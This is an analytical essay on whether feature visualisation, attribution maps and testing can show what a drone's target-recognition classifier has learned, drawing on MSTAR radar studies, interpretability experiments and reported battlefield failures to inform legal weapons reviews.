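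Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces published versions of the tank story back to the early 1990s without finding a primary source. The versions differ in almost every detail, including the decade, the country, the number of photographs, and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud. In some, the photographs differed because of how a laboratory developed the film. jefftk's *Detecting Tanks* points out that even the earliest tellings describe the story as a legend or possibly apocryphal. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, well-known critics of AI, called it a legend in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year without calling it one.

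The tank story probably began with a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. He had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone ever confirmed this. Gwern thinks the speaker may have been presenting work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank recognition study in 1964. If so, the criticism may have been wrong, because their method reduced the photographs to something like outlines and discarded overall brightness. The US Army classified their final reports, which would explain why nobody answered in public. The link to Kanal and Randall is a reasonable but unproven conjecture.

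A reviewer should not accept the tank story as evidence. The same caution applies to the popular story of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. That network existed, but Gwern notes that its developers deliberately trained it badly to test whether people would notice the fault.

Gwern also argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely vary the brightness and position of their training pictures, and they often start from a network already trained on a million or more varied photographs. This makes a crude shortcut like average brightness much harder to learn. Gwern also cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on another collection of car pictures, a clear loss but far from total failure. These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would fail exactly as the story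 describes, but they are less reassuring about a military sensor for which few pictures exist.

### The radar images that gave the answer away

In the late 1990s the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles. Researchers have used it ever since to compare recognition methods. Synthetic aperture radar made the images by combining echoes collected along an aircraft's path. Each image contains the vehicle, its radar shadow, and the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter. The standard test has ten types of vehicle, including the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer. The radar pointed down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images, so the two sets differ little.

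*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) summarises later findings. Schumacher and two other co-authors showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test pictures, and they warned against extrapolating the scores to real conditions. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the clutter alone, and it identified the right vehicle more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common types. When other researchers replaced the clutter in the test pictures with different clutter, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

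In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues investigated what a network uses when it can see the whole picture rather than only the clutter. They trained a network on whole MSTAR pictures until it scored 98%, then blacked out parts of the test pictures and ran it again. With the vehicle hidden, it got 27% right. With only the clutter visible, it got 23% right overall, but 70% for one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR70. With only the vehicle visible, it got only about a third right.

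These percentages may make the network's reliance on clutter look worse than it is. The training pictures contained no vehicles on a black field, so the low score for the vehicle alone may partly reflect the unfamiliar black area. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the hidden parts with artificial clutter instead. They also suggest that the network may have got 97% of the ZIL trucks right from clutter alone because it defaults to "ZIL" when uncertain. Some use of the surroundings may be legitimate, since radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, leaving traces of the vehicle's height outside its outline. The BTR70 result is harder to dismiss, because Belloni and colleagues link it to known similarities between the training and test clutter.

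*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, a 2022 conference paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, acknowledges the earlier findings about clutter but reports that its own network, also trained on MSTAR, classified the vehicles from target information alone. The evidence comes from heatmaps that mark the most influential parts of each picture and from two related techniques.

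Both findings can be right, because Zhou's experiment shows that the clutter contains information about which vehicle is present, whereas the Fraunhofer result is about what one trained network did with such pictures. The vehicles contain plenty of information too. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* cites a score of 97.2% for pictures that show only the target. A network trained on pictures that show both can learn to use the clutter, the vehicle, or a mixture of the two.

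How much a classifier relies on the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding clutter depends on the network's design and training. Li, Yang and colleagues measured these contributions in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) and found that different designs relied on clutter to different degrees. Belloni and colleagues varied the training instead. Their better network, which was also trained on shifted copies of the pictures, scored 98.17%. The same design without the shifted copies scored 95.51% and seemed to rely more on the background for four of the ten vehicles, including the 2S1. Both versions had first been trained on ordinary photographs. So even the better version had, at least in part, the two safeguards that Gwern describes, and clutter still influenced it.

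The Fraunhofer paper's claim of "no role" is still probably too strong. A heatmap shows where an explanation method locates the influence in the given pictures. It would be stronger evidence if the network's answers stayed the same when the ground under the vehicle was changed. A reviewer whose contractor offers such heatmaps could ask for that experiment as well. Published results about other networks, whether reassuring or alarming, can't show what the network in the howitzer drone has learned.

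### Equal scores, different behaviour

Engineers call this problem underspecification. The data do not determine which of several possible rules a network will learn, so networks can score the same in the test and behave differently in the field.

Take again the case in which every howitzer in the test stood in mud and every civilian vehicle on a road, so that the 2,000 pictures came from just two places:

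| | In mud | On a road |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzer | 1,000 pictures | none |
| Civilian vehicle | none | 1,000 pictures |

One network might respond to barrels and another to mud. Both would classify all 2,000 pictures the same way and get the same score, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. They disagree only in the two empty cells. For example, the mud network would select a farm lorry in a wet field, while the barrel network would ignore it. Real networks rarely follow a single rule, but the MSTAR results show that they can rely on both the vehicle and its background, in different proportions.

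More testing of the same kind does not help. If the developers took 30,000 more pictures at the same two places and the classifier made no mistakes, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would fall to 1 in 10,000, but both empty cells would still be empty. The bound would be correct for civilian vehicles on that road, but it would not cover lorries in fields.

The developers could fill the cells by photographing lorries in mud, and howitzers or replicas of them on roads. But they first have to think of testing for mud, and many other conditions could matter too, such as the season, the time of day, dust, the camera, or fresh paint. Ten conditions with two possible values each produce 1,024 combinations, and no test programme will cover them all with thousands of pictures each. An explanation of what the classifier responds to would be valuable mainly because it could show which combinations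 matter.

In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a 2024 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues also point out that a network's test accuracy does not show whether it has learned features that belong to the object or has relied on unimportant information. They compared six networks trained to recognise ten types of military vehicle from simulated radar images and tested on real ones. Three scored between 93.0% and 94.0%, although the smallest of these had 11 million parameters and the largest 134 million. Those scores do not show whether the three had learned the same things.

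Underspecification also complicates retraining. Training starts from random parameters, so if a contractor retrains the drone's classifier on the same pictures, the new version may rely on the barrel and the mud in different proportions and still get 980 howitzers right. To decide whether the weapon needs a fresh review, a reviewer has to judge whether the change was material, and an unchanged score is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

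### What happens when conditions change

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, publicly described one such failure in a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said that the program "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this second set of data.

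Simpson was more worried that the program still reported 90% confidence in its answers. The howitzer drone holds its fire when its confidence score is too low. If the Air Force program typically gave scores of about 0.9, as Simpson's remark suggests, a threshold of 0.8 would have let most of its mistakes through.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It comes from an officer's spoken remarks, which included a rounded figure but not the number of images the testers used. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell which change lowered the score. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described a switch between two sets of sensor data. Still, engineers expect this kind of failure. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted by Defense One, attributes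 it to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Collecting the missing images is especially hard for military targets, since a developer can photograph pedestrians from every side but not Chinese or Russian missiles.

The war in Ukraine has so far provided surprisingly little better evidence. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone pilot told Reuters that his crew could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI-assisted targeting (*Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge*). That is one success he chose to recount, and it concerns hitting the target more than recognising it. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its long-range drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). Those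 would be sensible features to use, but the ministry is describing what its system should do, and sensible features were also available to the MSTAR networks.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article repeats figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The technology is changing quickly, so these figures may understate what Maven can do today. Even so, the drop in bad conditions is a reason not to approve a weapon for use in all weather based on a single average score.

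An enemy can also change the conditions deliberately. In 2026 an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told The War Zone about fixed-wing drones that attack Russian supply trucks far behind the front (*Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). The software can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator, although the officer said that his unit leaves the decision to a person. Photographs soon appeared of Russian trucks with white zebra stripes or swirling leaf patterns over their green paint, apparently to confuse the software. Pictures collected before the campaign could not have been a random sample of these trucks, because their owners repainted them in response to it.

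None of these figures is a false-alarm rate for civilian objects, which is the figure a reviewer most needs. That rate would be difficult to obtain. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its own camera, so somebody would have to establish afterwards what it hit. Calculating the rate would also require a count of the civilian vehicles that the drone observed but did not attack.

### Does ignoring the unrecognised protect civilians?

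A developer might reply that the howitzer drone is designed to attack only what it recognises as a howitzer, so an unfamiliar civilian object should be safe even if nobody tested the drone on it.

The rule does make the weapon far less dangerous than one that attacked everything it did not recognise as friendly, but it protects only objects that score below the threshold. It did not protect the five civilian vehicles in the test, because the classifier recognised them as howitzers.

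The argument works only if unfamiliar objects get low scores, but a tracked crane might not. For example, a toy classifier could add 2 points for each metre of long thin tube and 3 points for tracks, then subtract 10 to get a total, z. It then turns z into the confidence score s with the same formula as the drone's classifier.

- A howitzer with tracks and a 5-metre barrel: z = 10 + 3 − 10 = 3, so s is about 0.95.
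- A lorry with neither: z = −10, so s is almost 0.
- A tracked crane with a 12-metre boom: z = 24 + 3 − 10 = 17, so s is almost exactly 1.

This classifier works well on howitzers and lorries, but it gives the crane a higher confidence score than any howitzer. Although a real network learns far more complicated patterns, it also has to score every picture, including pictures unlike any in its training data. When the Air Force program was given unfamiliar data, it did not flag the data as unrecognised.

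*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses experiments in which researchers made small changes to pictures and caused networks to take school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. The turtle error is the worrying one, because it puts a harmless object into a class that a weapon might attack. A weapon that ignores whatever it does not recognise as a target would not attack a bus it took for an ostrich. FAU's lecture notes describe a printed sticker that has a similar effect in the physical world. When researchers placed it beside a banana, several different networks classified the scene as a toaster.

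The researchers designed these pictures to cause mistakes, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary tractors or cranes would be mistaken for howitzers. They do show that a network can label something a "rifle" or "toaster" when no person would. Amoroso and colleagues also warn that an enemy could exploit this to make a weapon attack its own side or break the laws of war.

Sometimes the target class includes civilian objects even when the classifier makes no mistake. According to the Azov officer, intelligence staff may ask for a certain type of vehicle with a certain cargo. A camera can show the type of vehicle but usually not the cargo, and a lorry carrying flour may be the same model as one carrying shells. A weapon that has learned the class "lorry" will correctly recognise both as lorries. The same difficulty arises with the drone at Zaporizhzhia, which investigators think was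 seeking propane tanks. If they are right, the developers would have put the tanks in the target class themselves.

A low detection rate does not show that a classifier rarely selects the wrong objects. Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets concerns missed targets, and a classifier can miss most camouflaged howitzers while still mistaking many cranes for targets.

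The developers can train the classifier on tractors, cranes and other civilian machines labelled as non-targets, which should reduce false alarms on them. To check this, the reviewer needs separate results for the civilian objects that most resemble the target. Suppose the test included 1,000 civilian vehicles, of which 990 were ordinary cars and lorries and 10 were tracked cranes, and all five false alarms were cranes. The overall false-alarm rate would still be 0.5%, but the drone would have selected half of the cranes as targets.

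## What can feature visualisation tell a reviewer?

Feature visualisation is one way to look for the conditions that affect a classifier's score. A computer generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network, and people study the image to work out what that part responds to. If the howitzer classifier responds to mud, the image may contain something that looks like mud.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace feature visualisation to neuroscience experiments in which researchers look for the stimuli that make a particular brain cell fire strongly. An artificial network is much easier to study this way because a computer can calculate how each pixel affects each part of it.

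### From noise to a picture

The engineer first chooses what to visualise, which can be the classifier's final score or a unit. Units are the many small parts of the network that each respond to some pattern in the picture. A unit's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given picture.

The computer starts with an image of random noise and repeats two steps, often thousands of times:

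1. For every pixel, it calculates whether making that pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the activation, and by how much. These numbers together are the gradient.
2. It changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.

Each round replaces the picture x with x + η ∂a/∂x, where a is the activation and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. Researchers call this gradient ascent, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses it. Training uses the same calculus but changes the parameters instead of the picture.

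Gradient ascent climbs to a peak near its starting point, and that peak may not be the highest one. Different starting noise can therefore produce different pictures for the same unit.

It also matters which number is raised. If a classifier has many categories, the percentage it gives to "banana" can go up only because the scores for other fruit went down. The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) therefore recommends raising the category's raw score. For the howitzer drone, the raw score is z, which the classifier converts into a confidence score.

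Without further constraints, the result usually looks more like coloured static than a photograph. Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells (2022), in *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation*, describe scattered fragments with extreme pixel values and very fine patterns. To get something people can interpret, researchers subtract a penalty for pictures that look unnatural:

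x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

- x is a picture, treated as a list of pixel values.
- a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, or the chosen score, for that picture.
- R(x) is the penalty, which is larger the less the picture resembles a natural image by some chosen measure.
- λ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. If λ is 0, there is no penalty.
- argmax means "the x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible", and x* is that picture.

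In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post that made such pictures famous, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe adjusting an image of random noise until a network classifies it as a banana. This did not work well until they added a constraint, such as requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

### What the penalty adds and removes

The choice of R and λ affects what the reviewer sees. Suppose a unit responds to only two neighbouring pixels, each with a value between −1 (black) and 1 (white), and its activation is a(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. The gradient is 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so gradient ascent brightens the first and darkens the second. The table shows the final pixel values with no penalty and with two common kinds of penalty, using λ = 1.

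| Penalty R(x) | First pixel | Second pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (white) | −1 (black) | 3 |
| On extreme values: x₁² + x₂² | 1 (white) | −0.5 (dark grey) | 2.5 |
| On differences between neighbours: (x₁ − x₂)² | 1 (white) | 0.5 (light grey) | 1.5 |

The unit responds most strongly to white beside black. But the penalty on differences between pixels produces a picture of white beside light grey, which suggests that the unit responds to brightness in general. A reviewer who saw only that picture would misjudge how the second pixel affects the unit.

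Penalties for full-sized pictures work on the same principle. Mohamed and colleagues write that penalising extreme values stops a few very bright or dark pixels from dominating the picture, and that blurring the picture between steps removes fine patterns. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* adds that engineers can shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up.

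A stricter approach is to allow only pictures that a second network, trained to produce realistic images, can generate. Mohamed and colleagues report experiments in which the resulting pictures reflected what the units had learned rather than what the second network tended to produce. This finding is harder to rely on for a military classifier. With few photographs of howitzers available, the developers would probably train both networks on the same ones. If those all showed mud, the second network might add mud to its pictures even if the classifier had not learned to respond to it.

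The research group Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers adjust the procedure as well as the pictures. Researchers try a penalty and keep it if the pictures make more sense to them. Much of this effort goes into removing very fine patterns, which often activate units strongly but mean nothing to people. Nobody has shown conclusively that networks don't use such patterns to classify real photographs.

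Penalising fine patterns in a visualisation could mislead the reviewer. If the developers photographed every howitzer with one camera and every civilian vehicle with another, the classifier might have learned to respond to the faint noise that the first camera adds to its pictures. The penalty would remove that noise from the visualisation and might leave a convincing gun barrel.

The group makes a comparison with experimental psychology, where researchers who try many analyses and report only the one that worked have not properly tested a hypothesis. The same applies to a contractor who tries twenty settings and shows the reviewer only the clearest picture of a barrel. The reviewer would do better to agree the settings in advance and ask for every resulting picture.

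### Deep Dream in the weapons-review literature

Deep Dream starts from an existing photograph instead of noise. The engineer chooses a layer of the network, and the computer changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already responds to. Mordvintsev and colleagues use clouds to illustrate the resulting feedback. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first round of changes makes it look more like one. The layer then responds more strongly in the next round, and the process repeats until a detailed bird appears. Early layers tend to add strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers tend to add whole objects. The technique takes its name from the code that Google released soon afterwards. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) describes how that code grew into a small art movement.

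A Deep Dream picture is harder to interpret than one generated from noise, because it depends on the photograph as well as the network. In the Google examples, towers appeared on horizons, and birds and insects appeared on leaves. The feedback also exaggerates weak responses. If gun barrels grew out of the fence posts in a photograph of a farm, the reviewer would learn that some part of the network responds to posts a little as it does to barrels. The picture would not show whether the original response was strong enough for the drone to attack a fence.

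Deep Dream nevertheless appears in legal writing on weapons reviews. In his 2019 chapter on deep learning and target recognition, Hughes cites a *Wired* article about it and a website where visitors can make Deep Dream images. These citations come shortly after his notes on Article 36 and directly after others on simulation as a way to test complex technology and on the limits of deep learning. They show that lawyers in this field know of the technique, but not that it works for weapons reviews.

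### The dumbbells with arms

The best evidence for feature visualisation comes from pictures that Mordvintsev and colleagues generated from one of their networks for the category "dumbbell". The pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it.

The visualisation exposed this possible shortcut without new photographs and without anyone having to think to check for arms beforehand, which is an advantage over testing.

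The blog post doesn't report a follow-up test, such as giving the network a photograph of a dumbbell alone on a floor. The arms in the visualisations were a good reason to run such a test, but they don't by themselves prove that the network would have failed it.

The reviewer of the howitzer drone could ask for the same kind of picture. If the classifier had learned to rely on mud, raising z might produce several long tubes above a rough, dark texture, probably without a complete vehicle. If the developers had photographed every howitzer at the edge of a wood, there might be a ragged dark band behind the tubes. Even a reviewer with no engineering training could ask what the band was, and then order photographs of howitzers on open ground and of lorries beside trees.

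Interpreting the picture would still take some care. If the drone's camera were black and white, a rough, dark patch could be mud, gravel, foliage or the camouflage net over a gun. An engineer who expected the classifier to have learned camouflage would probably interpret the patch that way.

The method could also expose mistakes unrelated to the background. The toy classifier in the crane example added 2 points for every metre of long thin tube. A visualisation of its score would show a tube as long as the picture allowed. No howitzer has a barrel that long, so the reviewer might well realise that the classifier could mistake a crane for a howitzer.

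Engineers can visualise the units inside the network too. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the pictures to "automatic variable names for neurons", labels that help people keep track of what each unit does. For a unit that responds to cars, they visualised the patterns in the previous layer that activate it. The pictures showed windows above wheels, which is a sensible way to recognise a car. If the howitzer classifier combined a barrel with a hull and tracks beneath it, that would give a reviewer some reassurance.

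But a picture may show only part of what activates a unit. A unit whose picture shows a gun barrel, for example, might also respond to drainpipes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes units that have learned several types of feature, and Voss and colleagues acknowledge that their display of a unit's inputs cannot capture a position that responds to several very different things.

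### What people can predict from the pictures

A picture can look meaningful without helping anyone predict what the network will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the pictures help. They applied the version of the method described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, to GoogLeNet, a network trained on a large public collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet.

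In each trial, participants saw reference pictures for one unit, some that activated it strongly and some weakly. The reference pictures were either visualisations or ordinary photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. In the first experiment, the 10 participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference pictures did little better. Someone who knew the answer in 64% of trials and guessed in the rest would also average 82%.

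The visualisations helped, but ordinary photographs helped more, and participants who used photographs were also faster and more confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider when participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating pictures: 72% with visualisations against 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, which is mildly encouraging for a reviewer, since a lawyer may be able to use the pictures about as well as an engineer. The percentages are close to a best case, though, because the experimenters chose the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation.

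The reviewer also needs to predict what happens when the scene changes, for instance when the mud dries out. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, ran an experiment that tested something much closer to this kind of prediction. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. Those who understood what the unit responded to should have been able to tell which patch covered it.

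Participants who saw visualisations were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no reference pictures. Those who saw photographs or other kinds of reference picture scored 66% to 67%. A simple rule that ignored the unit and chose the copy in which the main object was easier to see scored 63%. The experiment was reasonably large, with 50 online participants for each kind of reference picture. The two lead researchers did only slightly better when they took the test.

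In the experiment, visualisations gave no substantial advantage over photographs. This weakens the main argument for generating them, which is that they could separate features that usually appear together in photographs. Photographs of dogs, for example, nearly always show both the eyes and the face, so they can't easily reveal which of the two a unit responds to. A generated picture could in principle show the eyes alone. A reviewer would hope to separate howitzers from mud in the same way.

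Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, even though larger and more accurate networks can make decisions more like those of people. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million pictures and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people did the same task as in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. With photographs as references, they scored about 80% on every network. Visualisations were less helpful than photographs wherever the researchers compared the two. The researchers did not test visualisations for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

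Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very extremes. Photographs at that percentile are still far from typical, yet performance with visualisations fell almost to chance. This is the most worrying finding for a reviewer, because most objects a drone passes will not be extreme cases for any given unit.

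These experiments do not show that visualisation is useless for finding shortcuts, because they tested individual units in networks that classify everyday photographs. They did not ask participants to find a flaw in a whole category, as the dumbbell pictures allowed people to do. An experiment closer to the reviewer's task would use several howitzer classifiers, some deliberately trained to rely on mud, and test whether people could pick those out from the visualisations. A ministry could run that experiment at little expense compared with a weapons programme. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000.

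### From some inputs to all likely inputs

A visualisation shows at least one picture that strongly activates the chosen unit or produces a high score. The reviewer needs to know how the classifier responds to every kind of picture the drone is likely to take in its operating conditions, and above all that pictures of civilian vehicles will rarely score above the threshold. Even a thousand visualisations would not establish this.

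The gap remains even if the visualisation is perfect. Suppose the barrel network and the mud network, which got the same test score, each also respond a little to the other's feature. The barrel (B) and the mud (M) each range from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The barrel network's score is z = 6B + 2M − 4, and the mud network's is z = 2B + 6M − 4. The drone's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a z of about 1.39.

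| Scene | Classifier that relies on the barrel | Classifier that relies on mud |
|---|---|---|
| Barrel in mud | z = 4, attack | z = 4, attack |
| Barrel on a clean road | z = 2, attack | z = −2, ignore |
| Lorry in mud | z = −2, ignore | z = 2, attack |
| Lorry on a clean road | z = −4, ignore | z = −4, ignore |

Both classifiers give their highest possible score, 4, to a picture of a barrel in mud, and their lowest, −4, to a scene with neither a barrel nor mud. A flawless visualisation would therefore show the reviewer identical pictures for both classifiers, although only one would make the drone attack a lorry in a wet field. The mud in the picture would be a good reason to investigate, but the reviewer would still have to test the drone's classifier on a lorry in mud to find out which one it was.

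Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version of this. They assume that somebody knows exactly which pictures give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. That person can always guess that a new picture's activation is halfway between the two, and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of using the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. No such method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether the new picture's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value, which is the question about the muddy lorry in the table.

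The proof concerns only what is guaranteed in the worst case, so visualisations can still often be informative in practice, and the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured suggests that they sometimes are. But a reviewer cannot tell from the pictures alone whether they are informative about a particular classifier. Geirhos and colleagues also found exceptions for functions that people already know a great deal about. For example, if engineers could prove that a score changes only very slowly as the picture changes, the highest and lowest points would reveal more about what lies between, but ordinary image classifiers do not come with such a proof.

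Networks may also process visualisations differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues generated visualisations for GoogLeNet's output categories and compared the activations they caused in each layer with those caused by photographs. If a visualisation of a cat captured how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through about the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for visualisations were hardly more similar to those for photographs of the same category than the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

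They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is slightly too strong for every use of the method, since the dumbbell pictures drew attention to something worth checking, regardless of which units they activated. Their practical advice is more moderate. They recommend using visualisations, combined with real examples, to explore and form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also advise against relying on the method when an outsider, such as a regulator, audits a network that others trained, because somebody who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading. A defence ministry that reviews a contractor's classifier is in that position.

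If a tree line appears in the visualisation, the reviewer has good grounds to withhold approval until the developers have photographed howitzers and lorries with and without trees. If it shows a clean barrel and tracks, the reviewer learns that this combination scores highly, which they already had reason to expect from the 980 correctly recognised howitzers. They still don't know whether tracked cranes, drilling rigs or lorries carrying pipes also score above 1.39, which is enough for the weapon to attack them even if other pictures score higher.

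A reviewer also cannot use a visualisation to estimate the false-alarm rate, because it does not show how often the drone will encounter anything like it. Gradient ascent searches among all possible arrangements of pixels, nearly all of which no camera will ever record. A strange picture with a high score may be harmless if nothing in the area resembles it, while an ordinary tractor that scores just above the threshold could cause a false alarm every day.

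Since photographs did better than visualisations in the experiments, the reviewer should ask for photographs as well. The developers could run the classifier over many hours of drone footage from the area and pick out the civilian objects with the highest scores, whether or not those scores were above the threshold. This would produce a list of real things that the drone might attack, in a form that any lawyer could understand. The list would still cover only what the camera recorded, so it would not include a tracked crane if none was working in the area during filming.

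## Can other kinds of explanation or proof do better?

If two classifiers both score highest on a barrel in mud, even a perfect visualisation cannot show which one relies on the barrel and which on the mud. An attribution map sometimes can. It marks the parts of one input that most influenced the classifier's output, so it starts from a real photograph of a howitzer or a lorry.

### How an attribution map works

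One way to make a map is to hide part of the photograph, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. The two classifiers in the earlier example scored photographs with z = 6B + 2M − 4 and z = 2B + 6M − 4, where B stands for the barrel and M for the mud. Both gave a howitzer in mud a score of 4.

| Part hidden | Fall in score, classifier that relies on the barrel | Fall in score, classifier that relies on mud |
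|---|---|---|
| Barrel | 6 | 2 |
| Mud | 2 | 6 |

The first map would be brightest on the barrel and the second on the mud. The reviewer would get from a single photograph the information that the visualisation could not provide.

The method works here because each feature adds to the score separately. Suppose a third classifier needs only one of the two features, so that z = 8 × max(B, M) − 4. If the engineer hides only the barrel or only the mud, the other feature keeps the score at 4, so the map is blank even though this drone would attack a lorry in mud.

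Belloni and colleagues probably met this problem with radar images. They moved a black square of 11 by 11 pixels, about 3.3 metres a side, across the images of each vehicle type and recorded how many the network still classified correctly. For several armoured vehicles, accuracy fell most when the square covered the high rear part, which on a tank is the turret. For a bulldozer, the blade and the cab mattered. These are sensible features to recognise a vehicle by, but for the ZIL truck, no position of the square made much difference. One explanation they offer is that the network could recognise the truck from several separate parts of the image, so hiding one left the others.

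The 2S1 howitzer shows the opposite pattern. When Belloni and colleagues left the vehicle and the surrounding ground visible, the network recognised 97% of the howitzers. It recognised 3% with only the vehicle visible and 8% with only the ground visible. The unfamiliar black areas may again account for part of the drop. Even so, neither area was enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the 97% came from the vehicle.

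A popular method called SHAP accounts for combinations by measuring how much each part adds to different sets of other parts and averaging the results. For the third classifier, the barrel adds 8 if the mud is hidden and 0 if it is visible, so its share is 4. The mud also gets 4, and the map is no longer blank. A fourth classifier requires both features, with z = 8 × min(B, M) − 4. SHAP again gives 4 to each, so the two maps are identical, even though a weapon using the third classifier would attack a muddy lorry and one using the fourth would not.

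Other methods use the gradient, as feature visualisation does, but a gradient calculated at one picture covers only tiny changes. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline picture x′, usually all black, to the photograph x:

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A_i is the influence of pixel i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The influences of all the pixels add up to the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline. But if a pixel is black in both, x_i − x′_i is zero, so A_i is also zero, however the network uses that pixel. Radar shadows are black, so Bauer and colleagues warn that maps made with a black baseline cannot show whether a network uses a vehicle's shadow.

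### Do the maps reflect what the network learned?

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the vehicle, but a program that only traces edges would do that too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones and draws the maps again. If a map hardly changes, it cannot contain much information about what the network had learned. The second compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

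Some widely used methods failed. Bauer and colleagues quote the conclusion that these methods were independent of the training data and the parameters, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) summarises the result likewise. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the responses of a late layer to produce a coarse heatmap. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network, not that its bright parts are the ones that matter.

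*Feature salience* (2026) adds to the doubt by reporting that attributions depended mainly on structural properties of the image that were unrelated to the associations the model had learned. A gun barrel, for example, is a long, sharp edge against the sky and might stand out in a map for that reason alone.

A contractor could deliberately make the maps misleading, as with visualisations. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* cites work in which researchers retrained a model to make its maps unreliable. The reviewer therefore has a reason to generate the maps independently, though that would not help if the contractor had already altered the network.

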